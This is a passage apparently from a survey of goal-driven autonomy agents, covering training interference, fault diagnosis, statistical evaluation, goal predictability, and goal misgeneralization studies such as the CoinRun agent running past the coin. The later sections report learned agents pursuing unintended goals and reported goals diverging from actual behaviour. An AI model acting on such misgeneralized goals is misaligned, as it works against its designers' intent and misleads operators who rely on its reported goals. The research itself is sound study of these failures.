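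The table shows the average number of seconds that vehicles spent waiting under five ways of controlling the lights.

| Control method | Light traffic | Heavy traffic | Larger network |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Fixed programs | 93 | 582 | 439 |
| Longer green lights for busy streets | 100 | 119 | 605 |
| Planner, once a vehicle has waited a long time | 95 | 435 | 341 |
| Planner, for predicted congestion | 88 | 121 | 321 |
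| Planner, for predicted and current congestion | 115 | 128 | 518 |

In heavy traffic on the network of 35 junctions, giving busy streets longer green lights worked as well as prediction and planning. On the network of 130 junctions, the same rule created new jams and did worse than fixed signal programs. There, planning for predicted congestion was the only method that got all the cars to their destinations within the time limit. It was also the only one that avoided gridlock over a full simulated day.

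The last row shows that giving a planner every goal that seems relevant can increase delays. When the agent also formulated goals for current congestion, vehicles waited longer in all three tests than with predicted goals alone. In light traffic, the agent called the planner 61 times instead of 15. Pozanco and colleagues don't explain the result, but a possible reason is that each plan overrides lights that may have been working well, and clearing one street sends its cars into the next.

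## Training the parts together and finding which one is at fault

LGDA learns its expectations and its goal values from the same games, and the two depend on each other. For each discrepancy, the agent stores a value for each goal it chose in response, and its expectations determine what counts as a discrepancy. When the expectations change, the same battle produces different discrepancies, and the goal values already learned may no longer apply.

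The Wargus battle with two unit types shows how this can go wrong. The agent expected its attack to give (2, 2, 0, 2), but it lost a unit and observed (1, 2, 1, 2), so the pattern was (false, true, false, true). If this happens often enough that the loss becomes the most probable result, the agent starts to expect (1, 2, 1, 2). The next time the attack succeeds, the agent observes (2, 2, 0, 2) and gets the same pattern, even though the attack has now gone better than expected instead of worse. The agent looks up the same values in both cases, so it may abandon an attack that has just succeeded.

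The values adjust eventually. With a learning rate of 0.2, each update keeps 80% of the old estimate, so the agent has to try the same switch after this pattern 11 times before less than 10% of the old estimate remains. For a rare pattern, training may end before that happens.

Goals also affect expectations, because the agent gets most of its experience from the actions its preferred goals require. If it gives up on a goal early, its expectations for that goal's actions stay unreliable. When it tries the goal again, many of the discrepancies it detects will be false.

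GDA-C avoids the first problem because Jaidee and colleagues fixed its expectations in advance. But it learns the values of its goals and the policies for reaching those goals in two parallel threads, so a goal's value partly reflects how its policy performed many games ago.

### Training order

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where an upper level picks subgoals and a lower level learns to reach them. While the lower level is still learning, the same subgoal leads to different results at different times. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) argues that the upper level can learn a stable policy only after the lower level has fully converged. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (2024) points out that stored experience also goes out of date, because it records what an earlier version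 of the lower level did.

The simplest remedy is to train in stages. Wender and Watson did this with a StarCraft agent, training its modules individually before combining them. LGDA could play with random goals until its outcome probabilities settled, then freeze them and learn its goal values. But random goals lead to different battles from those a skilled agent fights, so the frozen probabilities may be least accurate in the situations that matter most later. A second round of training with the learned goals would help.

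Joint training makes better use of each game because both parts learn from every battle, and the interference can be reduced. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a limit on how much the upper level's problem can change at each update if the lower level's policy changes only slightly. *HILONet* (2020) updates the lower level at every step but the upper level less often, such as every second step. It also keeps only a small store of experience for the upper level, so outdated records drop out sooner.

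*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) trains the upper level as if the lower level were already perfect. When the lower level aims for one state and reaches another, the program records the state reached as the subgoal. A goal-driven agent could correct its records in a similar way. If it stored the observed states, actions, goals and rewards, it could recompute its past discrepancies whenever its expectations changed, and relearn its goal values without playing new games.

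Jaidee and colleagues updated both of LGDA's case bases during play and didn't test another order, so their results don't show how much the interference matters in practice.

### Logging each kind of error

When a trained agent does badly, its score doesn't identify the part at fault. *OOM-RL II* (2026) calls this the outcome-diagnosis gap. If the convoy loses a ship to a warship, the agent may have missed the warship, mistaken it for a fishing boat, chosen the wrong goal, or positioned the escort badly.

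In a simulator, a tester can tell these errors apart because the program has a record of what really happened.

| Error | How the tester recognizes it |
|---|---|
| False discrepancy | The agent raises a discrepancy after a normal outcome |
| Missed discrepancy | An event that affects the task happens, and the agent raises nothing |
| Wrong explanation | The agent detects the event but names a cause that isn't in the simulator's record |
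| Wrong goal | The explanation is right, but another goal scores better when the tester replays the situation from a saved state |
| Poor execution | The goal is right, but an expert planner reaches it sooner from the same state |

The tester should count the last three errors only when the earlier steps were right. Otherwise a single missed warship would also count as a wrong explanation and a wrong goal, and the goal selector would look worse than it is. Checking for a wrong goal takes several replays per goal, because one lucky battle can make a poor goal look best.

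The log shows how often each part fails but not how much the failures matter. An agent that confuses fishing boats with coastguard vessels produces many wrong explanations, but they do no harm if the agent should pursue the same goal for either kind of boat.

### Replacing one part at a time

The tester can measure how much a part's errors matter by replacing that part with a perfect substitute, leaving the others unchanged and running the agent again. For example, the simulator's record can supply perfect explanations. Similarly, the hand-coded actor in Yuan and Munoz-Avila's corridor experiment ruled out poor execution as a cause of failure.

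Suppose an agent detects 90% of the events that matter, correctly explains 80% of those it detects, and picks the right goal for 85% of those it explains correctly. If a correct response requires all three steps, the agent responds correctly to 61% of the events that matter.

| Part replaced | Calculation | Correct responses |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| None | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 | 61% |
| Detection | 1 × 0.8 × 0.85 | 68% |
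| Explanation | 0.9 × 1 × 0.85 | 77% |
| Choice of goal | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 | 72% |

On these figures, the designers should improve the explanations first. But the last three rows assume that the remaining parts do as well on the newly corrected cases as on the others. The contacts that are hard to explain may also be hard to choose a goal for. If the agent picked the right goal for only half of those contacts, perfect explanations would raise the total to 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 70%, and improving the choice of goal would help more. So the tester has to run the substitution instead of just multiplying the accuracies.

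*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes such a test on a program that captions photographs. The program's first part lists the objects and activities in the picture, the second turns the list into 500 possible captions, and the third picks the best one. The researchers paid online workers to correct each part's output for 1,000 images, then fed the corrections back into the program.

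| Part corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|:---:|
| None | 57.8% |
| List of objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Possible captions | 59.3% |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the third part helped more than correcting the first, which the program's designers had expected to be the most worthwhile to improve. If the three improvements were independent, they would multiply to give 88.8%, close to the measured 86.9%.

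Independence still failed in individual cases. In one picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first part had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed it, the caption got worse and described a person, because a bear in glasses was too improbable for the second part's language model. Even after workers corrected all three parts, 13.1% of captions were unsatisfactory. The workers could correct only what the program gave them, and its vocabulary didn't include words such as "guitar".

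The choice of substitute also affects how much a successful repair reveals about fault. *MoDitector* (2025) tests self-driving software by replacing the output of the module it identifies as the cause of a failure. Substituting true object positions from the simulator repaired 89.2% of the failures attributed to perception. For the planning and control modules, the substitute was immediate braking, which repaired 100%. But braking can prevent a collision whichever module caused the danger, so these repairs are weak evidence that planning or control was at fault. Similarly, a substitute goal selector that kept the convoy in port would prevent ship losses even if the original goal selector was not at fault.

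Parts that learned together may also have adapted to each other's mistakes. If an agent often mistakes warships for fishing boats, its goal selector may have learned to investigate every fishing boat, and it would continue to do so after someone corrected the explanations. The tester should therefore run each substitution twice, first without retraining to find what is wrong with the current agent, and then after retraining the other parts to measure how much a better part would improve the agent.

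### Choosing what to compare with

These tests compare versions of one design, so they can't show whether a different design would do as well. McKenney and Ruml raised this objection to the evidence for ARTUE. A study of goal learning needs at least four comparisons with other agents.

| Compared with | What a win for the learning agent rules out |
|---|---|
| Hand-written goal rules | A designer's rules would have done just as well |
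| Random choice of goal | The goals are so good that any choice works |
| The best single goal, kept throughout | The agent learned only which goal is best on average |
| Reinforcement learning without goals | The same experience would have produced an equally good agent without goals |

The second and third comparisons are easy to confuse. Suppose one of five goals wins 70% of games and the other four win 40% each. Choosing goals at random would win 46%. An agent that learned to pick the best goal every time would win 70%, beating random choice even if it never used discrepancies. Only the comparison with a single goal would reveal this. The researchers should use the training games to choose that single goal, because choosing it from the test results would give it an unfair advantage.

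All the agents should have the same policies and the same amount of experience where possible. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) adds that researchers should tune the baselines' settings by the same procedure they use for their own system.

McKenney and Ruml's submarine study included another baseline, a planner that never updated its beliefs about where the submarines were. This planner did much better than the patrol that reacted to attacks, so much of their agent's advantage came from planning across possible worlds rather than from what it observed. An equivalent baseline for LGDA would be an agent that learns the average value of each goal and ignores discrepancies.

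### How many games a comparison needs

Chance can easily decide a short series of games. The number of games needed to tell a win rate of p from an even 50% is about

n = [(1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equal agents would appear to differ in 5% of such tests. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

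| True win rate | Games needed |
|:---:|:---:|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

These figures are for two agents that play each other. If each plays a third opponent instead, and one wins 60% of its games and the other 50%, detecting the difference takes about 388 games per agent.

Over ten games, the standard error of the win rate is about 16 percentage points. An agent would have to win at least nine games to reach 5% significance, and an agent with a true win rate of 60% does that less than 5% of the time.

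Jaidee and colleagues averaged ten tests for each point on GDA-C's learning curves and gave no confidence intervals. On the medium map, GDA-C sometimes lost to CLASSQL even though it led overall. They attribute this to the randomness of the game, which is plausible because an agent that wins 60% of its games will lose more than half the games in a ten-game series 17% of the time. At the speed their games ran, 194 games would take about 1 hour 40 minutes on the small map and 37 hours on the large one. Their direct comparison on the large map took 286 hours in total, so they could have run a longer test of the final agents.

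### Why one trained agent is not enough

Thousands of games with one trained agent measure only that agent's performance. Training again with a different seed (the number that starts the program's random number generator) might produce a much better or worse agent. For this reason, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats training seeds as the units of replication, and notes that 200 test questions don't count as 200 independent seeds.

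The standard error of an average win rate therefore depends on two kinds of variation:

standard error = √[(σ² + v/m) / n]

Here n is the number of separately trained agents and m is the number of games each one plays. σ is the spread of true win rates among the agents, and v is the variance of a single game's result, about 0.24 for a win rate near 60%. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive the same kind of split for classifiers. A larger test reduces only the second term, while more training runs reduce both. If σ is 6 percentage points, 200 games give these results:

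| Trained agents | Games each | Standard error (percentage points) |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | 200 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 40 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.7 |

Results can differ widely between seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs with the same reward. Each was statistically significant within its own run, so a researcher who had trained only once could have confidently reported either a positive or a negative effect.

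*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval averaged about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar scores, so a narrow interval from three runs can be misleading.

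Smaller improvements take many more runs to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that if scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points about 44, and a gain of 2 points about 99. Variation between checkpoints of the same run can't be used in this calculation because it doesn't measure how much scores vary between seeds.

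### Getting more from the same runs

Researchers can reduce the number of runs they need by giving both agents the same seeds, so that both face the same maps and starting conditions. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that if the two agents' results have correlation ρ and similar spreads, pairing helps as much as multiplying the number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ), which is ten when ρ is 0.9.

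Sharma tested this in an economic simulator with 44 runs. One policy lowered a measure of wealth inequality by an estimated 0.039. The 95% interval for the reduction was 0.027 to 0.052 with pairing, but without pairing it ran from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018. Pairing widens the interval if the paired results are negatively correlated, and it may help little in a game where two agents soon end up in different battles. Researchers should measure the correlation in a pilot study first.

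The usual interval for an average over n seeds, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

mean ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation between seeds and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. Say five agents win 52%, 58%, 61%, 66% and 68% of their games. The mean is 61%, s is 6.4 and t is 2.78, so the interval is 53% to 69%. With only the first three agents, t is 4.30 and the interval is 46% to 68%, which no longer excludes 50%. The textbook recommends bootstrap intervals when scores are skewed. These come from resampling the observed runs thousands of times and recomputing the average each time.

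Success rates of 0% or 100% need a different interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which gives 92.9% to 100% when all 50 seeds succeed. The same formula gives 72% to 100% for ten successes out of ten.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This reduces the influence of outliers, but it could also hide rare catastrophic failures, such as those T-ARTUE had when nobody corrected it. A study of goal-driven agents should also report the share of failed runs.

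A non-significant difference doesn't show that two agents are equally good. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison in which two methods differed by less than 0.006 after two runs each. The researchers wanted to show that the methods were within 0.01 of each other, but two runs gave them only about a 3% chance of doing so. Reaching an 80% chance would have taken 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical. LGDA's uncertain result against random goals also fits either no advantage or a sizeable one.

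Running many tests creates the opposite risk. Comparing an agent with four baselines on three maps takes 12 tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one result being significant at the 5% level. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test.

### Comparisons missing from the published studies

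Four of the goal-learning studies described earlier made the following comparisons:

| Study | Hand-written goals | Random goals | One goal throughout | Reinforcement learning without goals |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| LGDA in Wargus | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| GDA-C in Wargus | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Evolved priorities in StarCraft | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Subgoals in Boulder Dash | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

GDA-C has both ticks because of CLASSQL, which learns without goals and keeps refining one set of policies for the whole game. In StarCraft, the tick for one goal refers to a priority profile that stayed fixed during a game, and in Boulder Dash it refers to the planner working directly towards the final goal.

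Jaidee and colleagues could easily have compared LGDA with a single goal, since they already had the five policies and used them as training opponents. Without that comparison, LGDA's late winning streak against random choice could mean that it had learned which policy was best overall, not when to switch. GDA-C lacks a comparison with random switching. It beat an agent that kept one set of policies, but a version that switched at random whenever its lead shrank might have beaten that agent too. In Boulder Dash, the obvious hand-written rule to test is to go to the nearest gem.

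Neither Wargus study reports how much results varied between separately trained agents. The StarCraft study measured its learned profiles precisely over 10,000 games, but those games can't show whether another three-week run of evolution would have produced profiles as good.

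## How learning changes the predictability of an agent's goals

An agent that learns its goals may win more games than one with hand-written rules and still be harder to predict. To predict its goals, an observer has to answer three questions: which goals the agent can ever adopt, which one it will adopt in a given situation, and how that choice will change as it learns. Some of these questions can be much easier to answer than others for the same agent. LGDA, for example, can never adopt a goal outside its list of five, but nobody can say in advance which of the five it will prefer after another hundred battles.

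### Four kinds of goal knowledge

| Goal knowledge | Goals the agent can ever adopt | Goal in a given situation | Effect of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Those named in the rules | An observer can work it out on paper | None until someone edits a rule |
| Learned table over a fixed list | Those on the list | The highest value in one entry, apart from random choices | Each update can change at most one entry |
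| Goals computed from traces | The current state plus any recorded change | Requires a search for the nearest recorded state | None until someone adds recordings |
| Neural network | Depends on the network's design | Requires running the network | Any update can change any situation |

Even when rules are hand-written, an agent's goals take some work to predict. A rule with a blank, such as "put out any burning block", can produce a separate goal for each block, and when several rules apply, the observer has to work out which one the agent will follow.

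With the trace method, a designer can list the recorded changes but not the goals, because the agent forms each goal by adding a recorded change to its own state. For example, 100 replays with 200 usable moments each contain at most 20,000 changes, and a program can check whether any of them adds more than three bases. But if the agent already has eight bases and the nearest recording added two, its goal is ten, even if no recorded player had more than five. The agent's choice of change can also switch abruptly, because two almost identical states may have different nearest neighbours.

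The range of goals a network can produce depends on what its designers allow. The Minecraft network has a fixed list of goals, while the Boulder Dash network's list changes with the level but contains only gems and the exit. A network that proposes whole future states could propose any state it can represent, including impossible ones. Some networks choose actions directly, without representing a goal where an observer could look it up.

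In all four designs, the observer also has to predict how the agent will interpret what happened. LGDA chooses its goal from a learned table indexed by discrepancy, and the discrepancy depends on expectations that it also learns. An observer who knows the whole table can predict LGDA's goal for a given discrepancy, but would also need to know its expectations to predict its goal in a given battle.

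### Measuring predictability

Entropy measures how much randomness there is in the agent's choice. If the agent adopts goal i with probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of an agent's goal choice is zero if the agent always makes the same choice, and log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits if it picks evenly among five goals. During training, LGDA chose a goal at random with probability ε, which was 0.3 in its smaller battles and 0.1 in its larger ones. If the random choice covers all five goals, including the best one, the entropy is about 1.28 bits in the smaller battles and 0.56 bits in the larger ones.

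| ε | Chance of the best goal | Entropy (bits) | Chance of at least one other goal in 20 discrepancies |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 0.56 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 1.28 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.32 | almost 100% |

An agent that looks predictable at each step can therefore be hard to predict over a whole mission. With ε = 0.1, an observer who always predicts the best goal is right 92% of the time, but has a 19% chance of being right 20 times in a row.

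A network that never chooses at random has zero entropy in every situation, even if nobody can predict what it will choose, so entropy doesn't measure the observer's ignorance. A tester can measure goal predictability directly by showing people (or a program) new situations, having them predict the goal in each, and counting how often they are right.

Another useful measure is how often separately trained copies of the agent choose the same goal. If they usually do, an observer can predict much of an agent's goal choice from how it was trained. If they often differ, the observer has to examine each copy. The tester should switch off random choice first, since two copies with identical tables would otherwise agree only 85% of the time at ε = 0.1 (0.92² + 4 × 0.02²).

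Agreement also needs a correction for chance, because without one the copies can look much more alike than they are. Suppose each copy chooses "attack" 80% of the time and each of four other goals 5% of the time. Two copies choosing independently at these rates would agree in 65% of situations. If the tester observes 72% agreement, the corrected agreement is only (0.72 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

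To measure the effect of learning, a tester can count changes per update. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, define the change in one state s between an old policy π and a new one π′ as

W = ½ Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

where the sum covers all the choices a. If the agent always takes the best choice, W is 1 when the best choice changes and 0 when it doesn't. The average over all states is then the share of states in which the agent has changed its mind.

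### Reading a whole goal table

LGDA's goal table is small enough to check completely. A discrepancy has ten coordinates, each a match or a mismatch, which gives 1,023 possible patterns. With five possible current goals, the table has 5,115 entries, each holding a value for every possible next goal. At ten seconds per entry, a person could read the table in about 14 hours, and a program could list the preferred goals almost instantly.

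The designer could look for entries in which a risky goal has the highest value, and for entries the agent has never used, where the preferred goal reflects only the starting values. The designer could also look for entries in which the two best goals have similar values. For example, if the best goal has a value of 10 and α is 0.2, one battle in which that goal turns out to be worth 0 lowers its value to 8. The agent will then prefer the second-best goal if that goal's value is above 8. A list of such entries would show where the agent's behaviour is most likely to change next.

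This kind of check quickly becomes harder as the description of the discrepancy gets longer. With 20 coordinates instead of ten, the table would have more than five million entries, and reading them at the same speed would take about 20 months without a break. A program could still search for particular goals, but no one could review every entry by hand.

A designer who reads the whole goal table still can't tell what a goal label means in practice, because that depends on the policy behind it. For example, LGDA's GoofyTeam goal sends knights to attack archers first, which the name doesn't indicate. The designer can look this up because people wrote LGDA's policies. GDA-C keeps learning its policies, so the same label can lead to different behaviour a few games later, even if no value in the goal table has changed.

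### How quickly a network changes its mind

Schaul and colleagues measured how many states have a different preferred action after a single learning update, using two deep Q-learning agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari video games. One update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states on average for DoubleDQN, and about 6% for R2D2. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. An agent like DoubleDQN makes about ten million updates in training, so its preferred action in each state changes roughly a million times on average.

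In LGDA's table, one update can change at most one of 5,115 entries, whereas a 10% rate of change would affect about 510. An update to a network can have wider effects because all situations share the same weights, so adjusting them for one situation affects the rest. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that unintended changes in values and in choices lead to more of each other during training.

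Many of the changes do nothing to improve the agent. Schaul and colleagues found that the agent's choice of action still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when performance had levelled off. They ruled out two obvious causes, because most switches were between actions with different effects, and the switches continued when the agent learned from a fixed set of data. The rate fell sharply when the researchers replaced the deep network with a linear function.

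These figures are for single actions in video games, where the agent can often reverse a poor choice a moment later, but a change of goal can commit a convoy to an hour's sailing. A network that selects goals might change its preferences less often if its goals differ more in value than neighbouring actions do. Schaul and colleagues found that preferences changed less often with a training method that widened the gap in value between the best and second-best actions.

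### The case for explicit goals

Researchers have argued that agents with explicit goals, expectations and explanations should be easier to trust. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues attribute part of the interest in goal reasoning to the safety concern that more sophisticated systems may act against their designers' intent. Dannenhauer, in *Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents*, wants agents to use their expectations to notice when their own behaviour has exceeded its proper limits.

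If the convoy stops and the operator can see only the ships' movements, there could be many reasons for the stop. A GDA agent can report its goal (to identify a contact), its explanation (the contact is a warship) and its expectation (an escort will be within sight of the contact in 20 minutes). An operator who knows that the contact is a coastguard vessel can correct the explanation before the convoy loses an hour. If the escort isn't there after 20 minutes, both the operator and the agent can detect that something is wrong.

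Designers can also restrict what the agent does in pursuit of any goal. One method automatically builds each vehicle's controller from a logical specification. As long as the vehicle's sensors are accurate, this guarantees that it will, for example, search only inside its assigned region and turn back when fuel runs low. This limits the harm from a badly chosen goal, even if no one predicted that choice.

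One objection to letting an agent change its goals is that the operator then has to trust its choice of task as well as how it carries the task out. But a fixed goal doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, as with the car that kept turning its wheel on the ice. That is a good reason to let an agent change its goals, though it doesn't make the agent easier to predict. The operator may be giving up some predictability in return for better behaviour in emergencies.

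A report can also be wrong. An operator who acted on GATAR's first explanation for the mines would have searched for a fishing vessel that hadn't laid them. A clear explanation may even make things worse if people trust it more than its accuracy warrants. But explicit explanations can be tested. GATAR's own expectations exposed its mistake, and a designer could show operators how often each type of explanation has been right in the past.

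The more basic problem is a lack of evidence that explicit goals make learning agents more predictable. The experiments described so far measured victories, points, time and surviving ships. None tested how well people could predict an agent's next goal with and without access to its expectations and explanations, although such a test would be fairly easy to run. For now, the claim rests on reasoning about the agents' design.

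### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A reported goal is useful only if it matches what the agent pursues. Reinforcement learning can produce agents that perform well in training but competently pursue an unintended goal in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experimental demonstrations of this failure.

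In a well-known experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward had been correct throughout, but going right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, and the agent had learned to go right.

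They produced the same kind of failure in other games:

- An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half.

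This differs from a badly designed reward, where the agent scores well by doing something its designers didn't want, because here the reward is correct and the agent scores badly on it. It also differs from ordinary incompetence. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two by testing whether the pursuit of some goal or a fixed set of movements better explained an agent's path. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting point moved had a 7% probability. Their definition also requires the agent's reward to be low, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they don't formally specify how low.

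The wrong goal appeared consistently across several training seeds, so agreement between copies of the agent would have been high. That agreement would have shown that the behaviour was predictable, but not that it was right.

Looking inside the CoinRun agent could also have misled an observer. The agent had learned both a critic, which estimated how valuable each situation was, and an actor, which chose the moves. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. An observer who read those values would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 tests, leaving the positions the critic valued most. An agent like LGDA can't have this particular mismatch, because it chooses goals directly by their values.

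*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns from correct labels to predict whether computer code contains errors, an example that doesn't depend on physical position. The agent could learn to predict whether the code is correct, or what a human engineer would say about it. Both give perfect results in training if the engineer labelled all the training code correctly, but they differ on code designed to fool the engineer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the ways that general-purpose AI models can come to act against their developers' intentions.

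### How much variety training needs

More varied training can prevent the problem, but some tasks need more variety than others. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was also enough. In the cheese maze, by contrast, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

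In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one, from 0.001% to 10%, in three maze games. With standard training, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore may not be enough for other tasks.

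They also proved why training can fail to teach the right goal when only a small share of levels distinguishes it from the wrong one. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the two goals lead to different behaviour in 1% of training levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then gets an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible, so a training method that accepts any result within 0.01 of the best can produce that agent. If the goals lead to different behaviour in 90% of levels after deployment, and pursuing the wrong one lowers the reward by 0.8 in each of those levels, the average loss is 0.72.

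The proposed remedy is to train on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning a large difference between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. A program that selects high-regret levels will therefore keep presenting levels with the cheese elsewhere. In theory, if an agent's worst-case regret over a set of levels is within some small limit, its average reward on any mix of those levels is within the same limit of the best possible average.

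In the experiments, methods based on regret generally needed fewer of the rare levels. The most advanced one avoided the wrong goal in all three games at every nonzero share of rare levels, down to one in 100,000. But it relied on a program that calculated the best possible reward for each maze, and such programs are rarely available outside simple games. When it estimated that reward from the agent's own best results, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. The guarantee also assumes that designers can generate the rare levels and that the reward is correct in them.

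### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an observer could predict an agent's goals from its training alone. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents had one goal object each, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one object and then another. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

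The agents' preferences were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score, and the difference between two objects' scores determined the probability that an agent would choose one over the other. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would prefer in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. An observer who has seen an agent choose in enough new situations can therefore predict many of its other choices.

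Predicting preferences from training history is harder because early goals persist. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature, such as red or cross, has a value. Training raises the values of the goal object's features until their total reaches a target. In a simplified version, the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn:

| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
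|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

After the first stage, a black cross already has a value of 2 because of its shape. The second stage adds only the missing 2, split between black and cross. Nothing lowers the value of red, so the agent chooses the red cross about 73% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only the black one. Reversing the order of training would reverse the preference.

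In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young used the model, with one set of 57 fitted parameters, to predict the preferences of 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects. It predicted better than a version based only on the last stage of training. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it also made successful predictions for agents trained in two. A version that did not account for the order of the stages did almost as well, so order mattered less overall than the simplified example suggests.

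It's unclear how far such predictions extend beyond these mazes. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once. They found that shape usually influenced an agent's preferences more than colour did, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines followed colour. Someone who used either result to predict the other would have been wrong.

### Which problems remain when goals are explicit

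An agent with explicit goals can still learn the wrong rule for when to adopt them. Suppose every fast contact that the convoy agent met in training was also hostile. It could learn to send an escort after fast contacts or after hostile ones, and both rules would earn the same reward. The agent's behaviour would reveal which rule it had learned only when it met a fast contact that wasn't hostile, such as a coastguard vessel. The operator would at least see the goal "identify the contact" and could ask why the agent had adopted it.

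A learned policy can also fail to pursue the goal it is labeled with. If the CoinRun agent had a goal called "get the coin" and the same training, it could report that goal and run past the coin. A planner avoids this error because it searches for actions that, according to their descriptions, make the goal condition true. The Boulder Dash planner, for example, can't substitute reaching the right-hand wall for collecting a gem. But it still depends on recognizing objects correctly, and a learned detector that confused gems with something else would cause the same kind of failure.

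If a goal is a condition on the world, the agent can check whether the goal has been achieved. A CoinRun agent with the goal "the coin is collected" could detect that it had finished the level without the coin and treat that as a discrepancy. LGDA couldn't do this because its goals are only names for policies. GDA-C stores the last state its policy reached as the goal, so if the policy had learned to go to the wrong place, the check would still pass.

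*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests giving agents that propose their own targets an estimator to evaluate each target before they pursue it. The estimator can reject bad targets, which reduces goal misgeneralization. However, it has to judge whether and how the agent could reach the target, so it too can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

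### Freezing what the agent has learned

If designers stop all learning before deployment, the agent no longer changes, so they can test the exact agent they will use. They have to freeze every part that affects the choice of goal, which for LGDA means both its expectations and its goal table. But the agent then can't adjust its expectations to account for a lasting fault.

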